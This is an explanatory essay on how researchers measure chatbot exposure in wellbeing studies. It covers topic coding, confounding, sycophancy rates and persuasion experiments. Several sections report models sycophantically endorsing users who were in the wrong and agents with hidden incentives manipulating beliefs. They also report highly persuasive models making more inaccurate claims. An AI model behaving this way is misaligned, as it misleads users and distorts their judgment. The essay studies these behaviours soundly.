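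For severe reality distortion, by contrast, the 76 misses in the invented million conversations are too few among the unflagged conversations to matter, and the 999 false alarms cause nearly all the error. For a common feature such as agreement, the misses could matter a great deal. A researcher therefore has to check both flagged and unflagged conversations, and a random sample may not be enough. In the invented example, reading 1,000 unflagged conversations would have less than a one in ten chance of finding a missed case.

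*Who Is the Regression About?* also recommends that the people who label the sample not know the outcome. Someone who knows that B was miserable a month later may see more flattery in his transcript than someone who doesn't.

All of these methods need hand-labeled conversations from the same population as the study, selected with a known probability. Anthropic's 50 conversations don't meet that condition for its December traffic, because they came from users who had chosen to give feedback. The company couldn't have read a random sample of the live conversations, because its method protects privacy by keeping people from reading them. In a trial, participants can agree in advance to let researchers read what they write.

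## Are topic and emotional state part of the dose or facts about the user?

A classifier could correctly label the topic of B's conversation that night as a relationship and his emotional state as distressed. But B was already distressed about his breakup before he opened the assistant, so a dose defined as "minutes of distressed talk about a breakup" would partly measure the breakup itself.

### How OpenAI codes topic

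OpenAI's topic scheme comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues that has the same title as the four-country study described earlier. A language model assigns each user message to one of 24 categories, such as "tutoring or teaching" or "relationships and personal reflection", and the paper sorts these into seven groups. The model also receives up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" is unclear by itself.

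In mid-2025 the three largest groups were practical guidance (about 29%), writing (24%) and seeking information (24%). Over the year studied, 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, and OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* gives the sample as 100,000 messages a month. The mix of topics changes with the product. Multimedia reached 7.8% of messages after a new image generator came out, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These are shares of all messages, so they don't show how much any one person talked about a topic.

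People often disagree about what a message is about. OpenAI tested its classifiers on public conversations that people had labelled by hand. According to the blog Thoughtful Technologist, there were only 149 of these conversations, and the labellers' agreement with each other on topic had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 15% agreement, two labellers chose the same topic about 54% of the time.

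### Messages, conversations and users

A topic's share also depends on what the researcher counts. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations in a week. Ninety of them have only four-message conversations about recipes or spreadsheets. The other ten each have nine conversations like these and one 60-message conversation about a relationship.

| Unit | About a relationship | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
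| Messages | 600 | 4,560 | 13% |
| Conversations | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Users with at least one such conversation | 10 | 100 | 10% |

This may affect OpenAI's 1.9% figure. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and picked one message from each. In the invented example, that procedure would give about 1%, although 13% of messages are about relationships. The paper describes weighting by each day's message volume but not by conversation length. If conversations about relationships are longer than those about recipes, the true share of messages about relationships is higher than 1.9%.

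Giving each conversation a single label can also hide a change of topic. In their four-country study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's 24 categories but labelled each conversation once. For long conversations, they had the model classify the 11th message, with the previous ten as context. If B had started with a question about dinner and first mentioned his breakup in the 15th message, his whole night would have counted as cooking.

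Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a more flexible scheme, in which a conversation can have several labels. Anthropic adopted it after its human raters found that users combined topics. For instance, a conversation about a difficult colleague might also cover career plans and burnout. On a test set of 100 conversations, Claude's labels for the type of conversation matched the human labels 84.3% of the time.

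To study effects, a researcher needs each person's total, which a random sample of conversations estimates poorly. Anthropic found at most 1.15 conversations per user in each of its emotional categories and concluded that heavy users weren't driving its results. But if a sample includes one conversation in 100, and someone has 20 conversations about loneliness, the sample will usually include none of them.

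### One topic can hold very different exchanges

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that "seeking information" covers celebrity trivia, legal questions and the meaning of a symptom. When they used a program to group the conversations without fixed categories, health was the largest theme in India and Brazil.

Topic is also a poor guide to emotion. Anthropic separately asked Claude which conversations were emotionally significant to the user, and 14% of those fell outside all six of its emotional categories. Many were requests for medical information. Someone who asks what usually causes a breast lump may be terrified, but the topic is health information. Conversely, a request for a polite way to return an ex-partner's keys may involve no distress. If B asks for help with a message to his ex-partner, OpenAI's scheme would probably classify the request as "personal writing or communication",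 the same category as wedding invitations.

### Three things called emotional state

"Emotional state" can refer to the user's mood before the conversation, the emotion in their messages, or their mood afterwards, and an analysis must treat each differently.

| Meaning | How to measure it | B's night | Role in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before the session | Ask him before he starts | Miserable since the afternoon | Confounder, and perhaps effect modifier |
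| Emotion expressed during it | Label his messages | Angrier as the replies take his side | Partly a response to the model |
| Mood after the session | Ask him the next morning or a month later | Calmer, or worse | Outcome |

Like loneliness, mood before the session can both lead B to talk for longer and change how strongly the replies affect him.

The emotion in B's messages is harder to classify, because each message after the first follows a reply from the model. Suppose a researcher studying whether the model's agreement harms people adjusts for how angry B sounds halfway through the conversation. If the agreement made B angrier, and the anger led him to send a message he regretted, she has removed part of the harm she wanted to measure.

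Anthropic's study of changes in tone shows how difficult it is to separate a user's emotional state from the conversation's effect on it. For conversations with at least six user messages, the study compared the tone of the first three with that of the last three. The most common result was no change, and improvements outnumbered declines. This doesn't show that Claude improved anyone's mood, because people often end a conversation with "thanks, that helps" whatever their mood, and people who arrive very upset tend to calm down with time. The first three messages are also an imperfect baseline, since a user has normally read two replies before sending the third. Only the first message comes before any influence from that session, and it shows how the person writes, which may differ from how they feel.

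### People who feel low may seek out the assistant

In medicine, *confounding by indication* occurs when the reason for a treatment also affects the outcome. People take strong painkillers because they are in pain, so a naive comparison with people who don't take them would suggest that painkillers cause pain. Similarly, people may open an assistant because they feel low, and comparing users with non-users would then suggest that the assistant lowers their mood.

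A user's reason for turning to AI can also be hard to tell from the topic. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between how often they used generative AI and depressive symptoms. But students who used it for information or translation had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. The associations for writing and programming were a little larger than the one for companionship. Using AI for programming is unlikely to cause depression, but overdue assignments could lead a student both to ask for help with code and to feel low.

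### What a survey of 20,847 adults can't tell

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, conducted in April and May 2025. The respondents had opted in to online survey panels, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population. Respondents reported how often they used AI on a seven-step scale from "never" to "multiple times a day". They also filled in the PHQ-9, which scores depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 27, with a score of at least 10 indicating moderate or worse depression.

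About 10% of respondents used AI at least once a day. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar characteristics, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The difference was no larger for the most frequent users, although the margins of error overlap too much to show that it was smaller. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

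Even a steadily rising gradient wouldn't have shown that AI was the cause. Epidemiologists often treat a gradient as a sign of causation, but one could also appear if people use an assistant because they feel low and those who feel worst use it most. The survey's figures are consistent with either direction of causation. Before adjustment, 32.0% of daily users had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Equally, about 12.5% of people with such symptoms used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of people without them. The odds ratio is 1.35 both ways, because it doesn't depend on which variable is treated as the cause.

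Perlis and colleagues say that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, with depression causing AI use, and with neither causing the other. They had no record of earlier psychiatric diagnoses. They adjusted for social media use, but this did not change the association.

Knowing the topic might have helped, but the survey recorded only whether people used AI for work, school or personal purposes. Only personal use was associated with more symptoms, by 0.31 points, and that category covers both asking for a recipe and talking about a breakup. One of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre wanted to know whether people had used AI for emotional advice, for information or to improve their writing. Even that answer would not have shown whether AI use led to symptoms or symptoms led to AI use, since people ask for emotional advice when they are already upset.

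### The same team's follow-up

Most of the same researchers then used survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to follow people over time. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used target trial emulation, a method in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then analyse existing data to imitate it as closely as possible. The "treatment" was using AI at least several times a week.

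Frequent users' PHQ-9 scores at follow-up differed from other people's by −0.18 points (confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* reports that the team now suspects confounding produced the earlier association.

The result makes a large average harm less likely, but only 3,109 of the 19,099 people (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. If people whose mood got worse were less likely to return, the study could have missed some harm. It also grouped people by how often they used AI at the start, regardless of what they used it for, so a small group who talked about their despair every night would hardly affect the average.

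Researchers can also check their results by leaving out people who already have symptoms. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, which emulates a trial of diets, repeats its analysis without participants who were depressed or taking antidepressants at the start. In a study of AI use, this would reduce confounding by indication, but it would also exclude the users who may be most at risk.

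### When mood and use influence each other

Measuring mood once at the start is not enough if use changes from day to day. B's mood on Monday affects whether he talks to the assistant that evening. The conversation affects his mood on Tuesday, which affects whether he talks to it again. This is *time-varying confounding*, because Tuesday's mood is both a result of Monday's conversation and a confounder for Tuesday's.

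An invented example shows why ordinary adjustment fails. Two hundred people each have a breakup on Sunday. On Monday, a coin toss decides which 100 of them talk to the assistant. By Tuesday, 30 of those 100 feel low, compared with 70 of the others. Everyone then chooses whether to talk to the assistant on Tuesday, and 80 of the 100 people who feel low do so, compared with 20 of the 100 who feel fine. Suppose Tuesday's conversations have no effect. On Wednesday, people who felt low on Tuesday have a distress score of 8, and the rest score 4.

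Monday's conversation therefore reduced Wednesday's distress by 1.6 points, from an average of 6.8 to 5.2. If the researcher ignores Tuesday's mood, Tuesday's conversation looks harmful, because people who talked that day average 7.2 and those who didn't average 4.8. If she compares only people with the same mood on Tuesday, Tuesday's conversation no longer looks harmful, but she also misses Monday's benefit, because Monday's conversation worked by improving Tuesday's mood.

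A *marginal structural model*, developed by the epidemiologist James Robins, uses weights instead. The researcher estimates the probability of each person's actual choice, given their mood and earlier use, and weights that person by one divided by that probability.

| Mood and choice on Tuesday | People | Probability of that choice | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, talked | 80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 |
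| Low, didn't talk | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| Fine, talked | 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |
| Fine, didn't talk | 80 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 100 |

In the weighted data, people who felt low were no more likely to talk than people who felt fine. People who talked on Tuesday and people who didn't now both average 6 points on Wednesday, so talking no longer falsely appears harmful. Monday's benefit of 1.6 points remains, because the researcher never held Tuesday's mood constant. In a longer study, she multiplies each person's weights across the days.

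The method requires the researcher to measure mood before each day's use, the use itself, and anything else that affects both, such as sleep or another quarrel. If B's ex-partner phones on Tuesday afternoon and nobody records it, the bias returns. The data must also include, for every mood, people who use the assistant and people who don't. If only one in 100 very distressed people stays away from it, that person gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the result.

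Even with a good classifier, transcripts can't show people's moods on days when they don't use the AI, so researchers need short daily questionnaires as well as logs. *Causal Inference*, by Hernán and Robins, covers these methods in detail, and studies of other habits already collect repeated measurements. For example, *Physical activity across midlife and health-related quality of life in Australian women* defines its exposure as a pattern of exercise over 15 years of surveys.

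### A rule for topic and emotion

A feature belongs in the dose if it describes the interaction itself and if the researcher can say what the same person, starting in the same mood, would have received instead.

Topic can meet this condition. The MIT and OpenAI trial assigned it at random, so the alternative was clear. But if the study is about agreement, the topic of the first message is a fact about the user's situation, and researchers should compare people who started with similar topics. They shouldn't adjust for later changes of topic, because the assistant may have caused them.

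Emotion in the assistant's replies, such as warmth or anger, also belongs in the dose. The user's mood before the conversation doesn't, but researchers should adjust for it and report results separately by starting mood. Emotion the user expresses after the first reply is partly an effect of the conversation, so it doesn't belong in the dose either.

Counting "minutes of distressed conversation" as the dose breaks this rule and can make a helpful assistant look harmful. B's dose would be 60 minutes if the replies calm him within an hour, and 210 if they keep him upset all night. Low doses would then go with better outcomes simply because good replies end the distress sooner.

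## How should a model's agreement with the user be counted?

Agreement is a property of the assistant's replies, so it can be part of a dose, but it is hard to decide what to divide the number of agreements by. Suppose two conversations each have 50 turns, the user makes one claim per turn, and the assistant agrees with 45 of the claims. In the first conversation, the user is wrong ten times, and the assistant agrees with five of those claims. In the second, the user is wrong five times, and the assistant corrects all five.

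| | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all claims | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Agreement with true claims | 40 of 40 (100%) | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| Agreement with false claims | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Unwarranted agreements received | 5 | 0 |

The overall rate of 90% hides the difference. The rate for false claims describes how the model behaves, and the count of unwarranted agreements is the user's dose. They are related as follows:

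unwarranted agreements = claims × share that are false × share of false claims the model agrees with

If a model accepts half of all false claims, a user who makes four of them receives two unwarranted agreements, and a user who makes 40 receives 20. A user who makes few false claims can therefore get a tiny dose even from a very sycophantic model. Researchers also need to measure how often the model accepts true claims, because a model that rejected every claim would have a perfect score of 0% on false ones.

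How often a model agrees with users' false claims is fairly easy to measure for factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test in which users' statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

It also cites a graded measure, which compares the change in the model's probability for an answer with the change justified by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. A user's opinion is some evidence, so the model's probability should change a little. Suppose the model first gives the user's answer a 20% chance, and people are twice as likely to state this opinion when it is true as when it is false. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If the model moves to 70%, the extra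 37 points are sycophancy.

### Four kinds of agreement

B mostly wants something other than for the assistant to judge whether a claim is true that night. The assistant can side with him in at least four ways, and each has its own test of whether the agreement is warranted.

| Kind | A reply to B | Unwarranted if |
|---|---|---|
| Factual agreement | "Yes, most couples who split up stay apart" | The claim is false |
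| Validation of feelings | "Anyone would be hurt by that" | It treats his hurt as proof that she wronged him |
| Praise | "You've been very mature about this" | He hasn't |
| Endorsement of an action | "You were right to ignore her calls" | Ignoring them was unfair or unwise |

A single reply can contain several of these. "Of course you're furious, but don't send that message" validates a feeling and opposes an action, so a researcher who codes only "agrees" or "disagrees" will miss one of the two. The kinds can also conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you." The model contradicts the user's claim but still tells them what they hoped to hear. Cheng and colleagues call this affirmation of the person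 *social sycophancy*.

Searching for phrases like "you're right" won't find much of a model's agreement with the user. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed and asked whether he was in the wrong. The model answered that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Studies have mostly built their own measures of this kind of agreement, though Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) now offer a psychometrically validated one in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*.

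### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

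A second classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It labelled 9% of the conversations sycophantic. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

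Anthropic suggests that pushback from users helps explain the high sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains, and the sycophancy rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without. But if pushback has the same effect in every domain, the extra six percentage points would explain only about half a point of the 16-point gap. Hearing only one side of a quarrel is probably more important. The 18% is also hard to interpret because Claude can only fail to keep its position if someone challenges it, so the classifier has an extra way to find fault in conversations with pushback.

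Recording only whether a conversation included sycophancy gives researchers little information about dose. Like OpenAI's emotional labels, the label is the same whether the behaviour occurred once or many times. It doesn't show which of the four behaviours occurred, and unlike Anthropic's ratings of reality distortion potential, the published rates don't include levels of severity. Because the sample has only one conversation per user, it can't show how much sycophancy anyone encountered across conversations.

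The rates also have the wrong denominator for comparing domains, because they include conversations in which there was nothing to object to. Suppose half of the people asking about relationships have a plan that deserves an objection, compared with 18% of everyone asking for guidance. Claude would then fail to object to half of those plans in both groups (25 ÷ 50 and 9 ÷ 18), and the difference between 25% and 9% would come entirely from how often users have such plans. Anthropic could test this by having people judge, from the user's messages alone, whether there was anything to object to.

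### The experiments in *Science*

Cheng and colleagues' paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, is best known for its finding that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. For 3,027 requests for personal advice, they compared the answers of 11 models with answers from professional columnists and top-rated comments on Reddit, a discussion site. A language model labelled each answer, and the *action endorsement rate* was

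explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit disapprovals)

The human rate was 39%. In the preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the rates for the individual models, which run from 77% to 94% and average 87%. The gap on these questions is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models' rate is more than twice the human one, so "49% more often" makes the difference sound smaller than it is.

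The formula leaves out every answer that took no explicit position, which was 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. There was a good reason to drop them. Two human labellers agreed 84% of the time when separating explicit endorsement from disapproval, but only 49% of the time when they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. But a user reads all the answers, and explicit endorsements made up about 25% of all the models' answers and 12% of the human ones. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points. According to the preprint, the rate for two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, is lower than the human rate.

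A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0%. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This result corresponds to the "false claims" row of the first table and, taken alone, has the same weakness. The models had to give a one-word verdict, and a coin toss would also have cleared about half of these posters. The rate for posters whom the community judged to be in the right would show how much of the 51% is a bias towards the user.

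The paper then reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Some got a reply or a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

| Participants | What they did | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Read a warm or machine-like reply about an imagined conflict | +2.07 | −1.34 |
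| 801 | Read a reply said to come from a human or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The numbers are the differences between approval and disapproval. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a view. Neither the warm style nor the supposed author significantly affected these two outcomes, so the effects came from agreement rather than friendliness. In the live chat, the approving model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so the approving side of the comparison was realistic.

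The disapproving side in these experiments was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments therefore compare approval with condemnation, and they test the presence of sycophancy against its absence rather than different doses of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they treated sycophancy as binary and had no neutral group, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

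In the live chat, the 25% increase implies average ratings of roughly 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves at 4.2, the whole difference is harm done by approval. If they would have rated themselves at 5.2, approval had no effect and disapproval made people more contrite. The results are consistent with either explanation, or with a mix of the two.

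### Graded and repeated agreement

Two later 2026 studies come closer to testing a dose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They discussed situations in which they had done or were considering something unwise, so most of the agreement was probably unwarranted.

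Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was also 0.37 points weaker. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their intellectual humility didn't change.

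Everyone had the same number of sessions, so the study can't show what effect six or 24 would have had. In the week-by-week results, the shift in whom people preferred to ask appeared early and then stayed about the same size. Only the feeling that the chatbot understood them grew from session to session, even though it kept no memory of earlier ones. A cumulative dose may therefore suit that feeling better than it suits the change in whom they preferred to ask.

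Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation experiment on interpersonal conflict with 1,099 people, this time with a neutral comparison. The sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The experiment measured different outcomes from the *Science* study, but its result makes it more plausible that condemnation produced part of the effect in that study.

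Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, varied the strength of agreement. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or had no chat.

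The researchers measured sycophancy mainly as the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning, and rated agreement and flattery separately. The main measure doesn't require knowing who is right. People lean both ways on the same decision, so if the chatbot raises different arguments depending on which way the user leans, it is following the user. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely.

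| Group | Arguments that supported the user | Gap between people who leaned opposite ways, compared with no chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.22 standard deviations narrower |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 0.03 narrower (not significant) |

Although the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, it moved people away from their first inclination, probably because it also gave them information. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had predicted the opposite. More sycophancy weakened the effect. Across the tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. This is the closest thing yet to a dose-response slope for agreement, although two assigned levels can't show whether the relationship is linear. The share of supporting arguments predicted the gap better than ratings of agreement did, and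 flattery predicted it worst, so compliments are the wrong thing to count for decisions like these. However, none of the tasks resembled B's quarrel, where the assistant has few facts to offer beyond those B provides.

### Compared with what?

The effect shown in the same table depends on the comparison. The more sycophantic chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than an ordinary chatbot did, but it made no detectable difference compared with no chatbot.

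In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin objects to the *Science* paper on this basis. He accepts that the experiments show what a more sycophantic AI does compared with a less sycophantic one, but argues that whether people are worse off for using it depends on what they would otherwise have done. Few of them would have consulted Reddit, an advice columnist or an AI with instructions to condemn them. Many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than the AI. To show how much the alternative matters, Tappin cites an experiment in which fifteen minutes with an older chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to an anonymous stranger online, whereas watching YouTube or sitting alone had no effect.

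Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related doubt in a July 2026 letter to *Science*. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's remark that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically."

The best reply, Cheng and colleagues' *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* in the same exchange of letters, argues that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect the AI to play. Many people treat it as a neutral outside opinion, so the fair comparison is with humans who have no stake in the conflict. A friend also has a reputation to protect and a relationship that will outlast the quarrel. B knows that his sister may be taking his side when she says he did nothing wrong, so the same sentence may carry more weight from an assistant he takes for an impartial judge. One of the *Science* experiments supports this, since agreement had a larger effect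 on people who thought the adviser was objective.

The reply justifies using strangers to measure how far a model falls short of impartial advice, but it doesn't answer Tappin's question about the net effect of using a model. Cheng and colleagues concede that nobody knows how friends and family would compare. The net effect will also differ between people. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), an interview study of LGBTQ+ people, some participants valued a chatbot's agreeableness because they lacked a comparable network of human support. Their alternative to the chatbot may be talking to no one.

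Some researchers would count only agreement above the baseline toward the dose. Suppose B asks 20 times that night whether he was in the right, and the assistant sides with him 16 times. The rates below for strangers and for a typical model come from the advice questions in the *Science* study, and the other numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Times it would side with B | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|
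| The truth, from someone who knows both sides | 6 | 10 |
| Strangers (39%) | 8 | 8 |
| A typical AI model (87%) | 17 | −1 |
| His sister | 18 | −2 |
| No conversation | 0 | 16 |

B read the same 16 replies in every row, so minus two can't be the number of agreements he received. Only the first row describes something in the conversation, provided that the assistant's 16 include all six cases in which he deserved support. Comparing models is especially risky because it hides any flaw they all share. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

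The dose is clearer when defined as the number of unwarranted agreements of each kind, with the sister and the strangers included in the comparison condition instead. Where nobody can establish the merits, as with much of B's quarrel, a researcher can report all agreement and say that the warranted part is unknown. Researchers must measure separately what the assistant replaced. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support they had sought, but researchers couldn't tell from the transcripts whom anyone would have asked instead. A researcher could ask people this before they start typing.

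## What counts as a persuasion attempt?

An assistant can also influence people by pressing them towards something they weren't inclined to do. During B's night, the assistant advised him several times not to call his ex-partner. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) follows communication research in defining persuasion as influence that is intentional, isn't coercive, and works through symbols such as language. "Intentional" is hard to apply here because a transcript doesn't show what a model intended, if it intended anything.

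Researchers have used four proxies for a persuasion attempt. Some check whether the operator (the company or researcher who set up the model) told the model to persuade. Some look for a technique in the text, such as an appeal to guilt. Some count claims that favor one side, whether or not anyone meant to persuade. Others measure whether the person's belief changed. Four invented versions of B's night show how much the results can differ.

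| What happens | Instruction | Technique | One-sided claims | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator tells the model to promote a dating app, but the subject never comes up | Yes | No | No | No |
| Without any instruction, the model writes "she's laughing at you with her friends", and B doesn't believe it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model calmly gives three true reasons not to call and none to call, and B decides not to | No | No | Yes | Yes |
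| The model gives three reasons on each side, and B decides not to call | No | No | No | Yes |

An experimenter can easily instruct a model to persuade, but users and outside researchers usually can't see the instruction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to agents with hidden incentives and learned about the incentives only at the debriefing. A model may also try to persuade without being instructed to, and *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tests for this.

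The instruction to persuade may not matter much. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. When told to inform rather than persuade, it still reduced belief substantially. Only removing the facts and arguments greatly weakened the effect. The "inform" group had just 127 people, and the researchers designed the study to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller drop. Even so, a dose based on the instruction to persuade would be zero for this group, although its beliefs clearly changed.

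### Why a change of belief can't be the dose

*MA²P* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether persuasion has succeeded, meaning that the other party shows interest, agrees, or wants to learn more. This judgment measures an outcome, and a dose has to be separate from the outcome it is used to predict.

The same kind of attempt can also have different effects. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who talked to a manipulative agent moved 15.3 points towards its objective on a 100-point scale. Those who also saw on-screen labels identifying its manipulative tactics during the conversation moved only 3.3 points. If belief change were the dose, the labels would have removed 78% of the exposure, even though the agent was trying to manipulate both groups.

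Individual changes are noisy too. The shifts in the group without labels had a standard deviation of 25 points. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of that group moved away from the agent's objective and would have received a negative dose of persuasion.

### The Hackenburg experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

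People in the average condition moved 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect was 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 11.8 for the March 2025 version. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Every model had instructions to persuade, so the instruction alone can't explain these differences. The researchers also randomly assigned one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy and moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points.

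Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count checkable factual claims and found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive (correlation 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the randomised conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

### Are claims per conversation a usable dose?

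Claims are fairly easy to count. GPT-4o's counts for 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the researchers chose these messages to be spread evenly from zero to ten claims, which makes a high correlation easier to get than with ordinary messages, which averaged 0.7 claims. Counts can also correlate highly without being equal.

The number of claims counted per message can vary a lot between studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same issues, and found 2.01 claims per message. The paper gives a newer model as the most obvious explanation, but didn't test this.

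The number of claims also explains differences between conversations better than it explains the overall effect. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 points each accounts for 1.7 of the 9.4 points. If the same linear trend held down to zero claims, a conversation with no checkable facts would still move people by 7.7 points. Presumably, some of that shift comes from arguments that contain no checkable facts.

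The experiment randomized strategies rather than claims, and a strategy can also change the length and tone of replies. The correlation of 0.76 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), limited an AI to messages of about 51 words, written at human speed. This reduced its effect by 4.2 points, to the level of coached elite debaters. The result fits the idea that claims matter, but the limits also changed message length and speed.

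The coaching had raised the number of claims the debaters made by about 1.6 per conversation, while their persuasiveness rose by a non-significant 1.0 point. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gain was 0.5, so the non-significant result doesn't count against the theory either. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) assigned the amount of detail directly, but it varied facts, citations and statistics together.

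The right measure of dose also depends on the outcome. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an information-based strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour. The amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with attitude change and −0.16 with behaviour change. A count of facts therefore may not predict whether B will make the call.

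### What accuracy adds

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50. Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The table compares the average with the 500 conversations that the researchers' statistical model predicted would be most persuasive.

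| | Average | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation, roughly | 0.9 | 6.6 |

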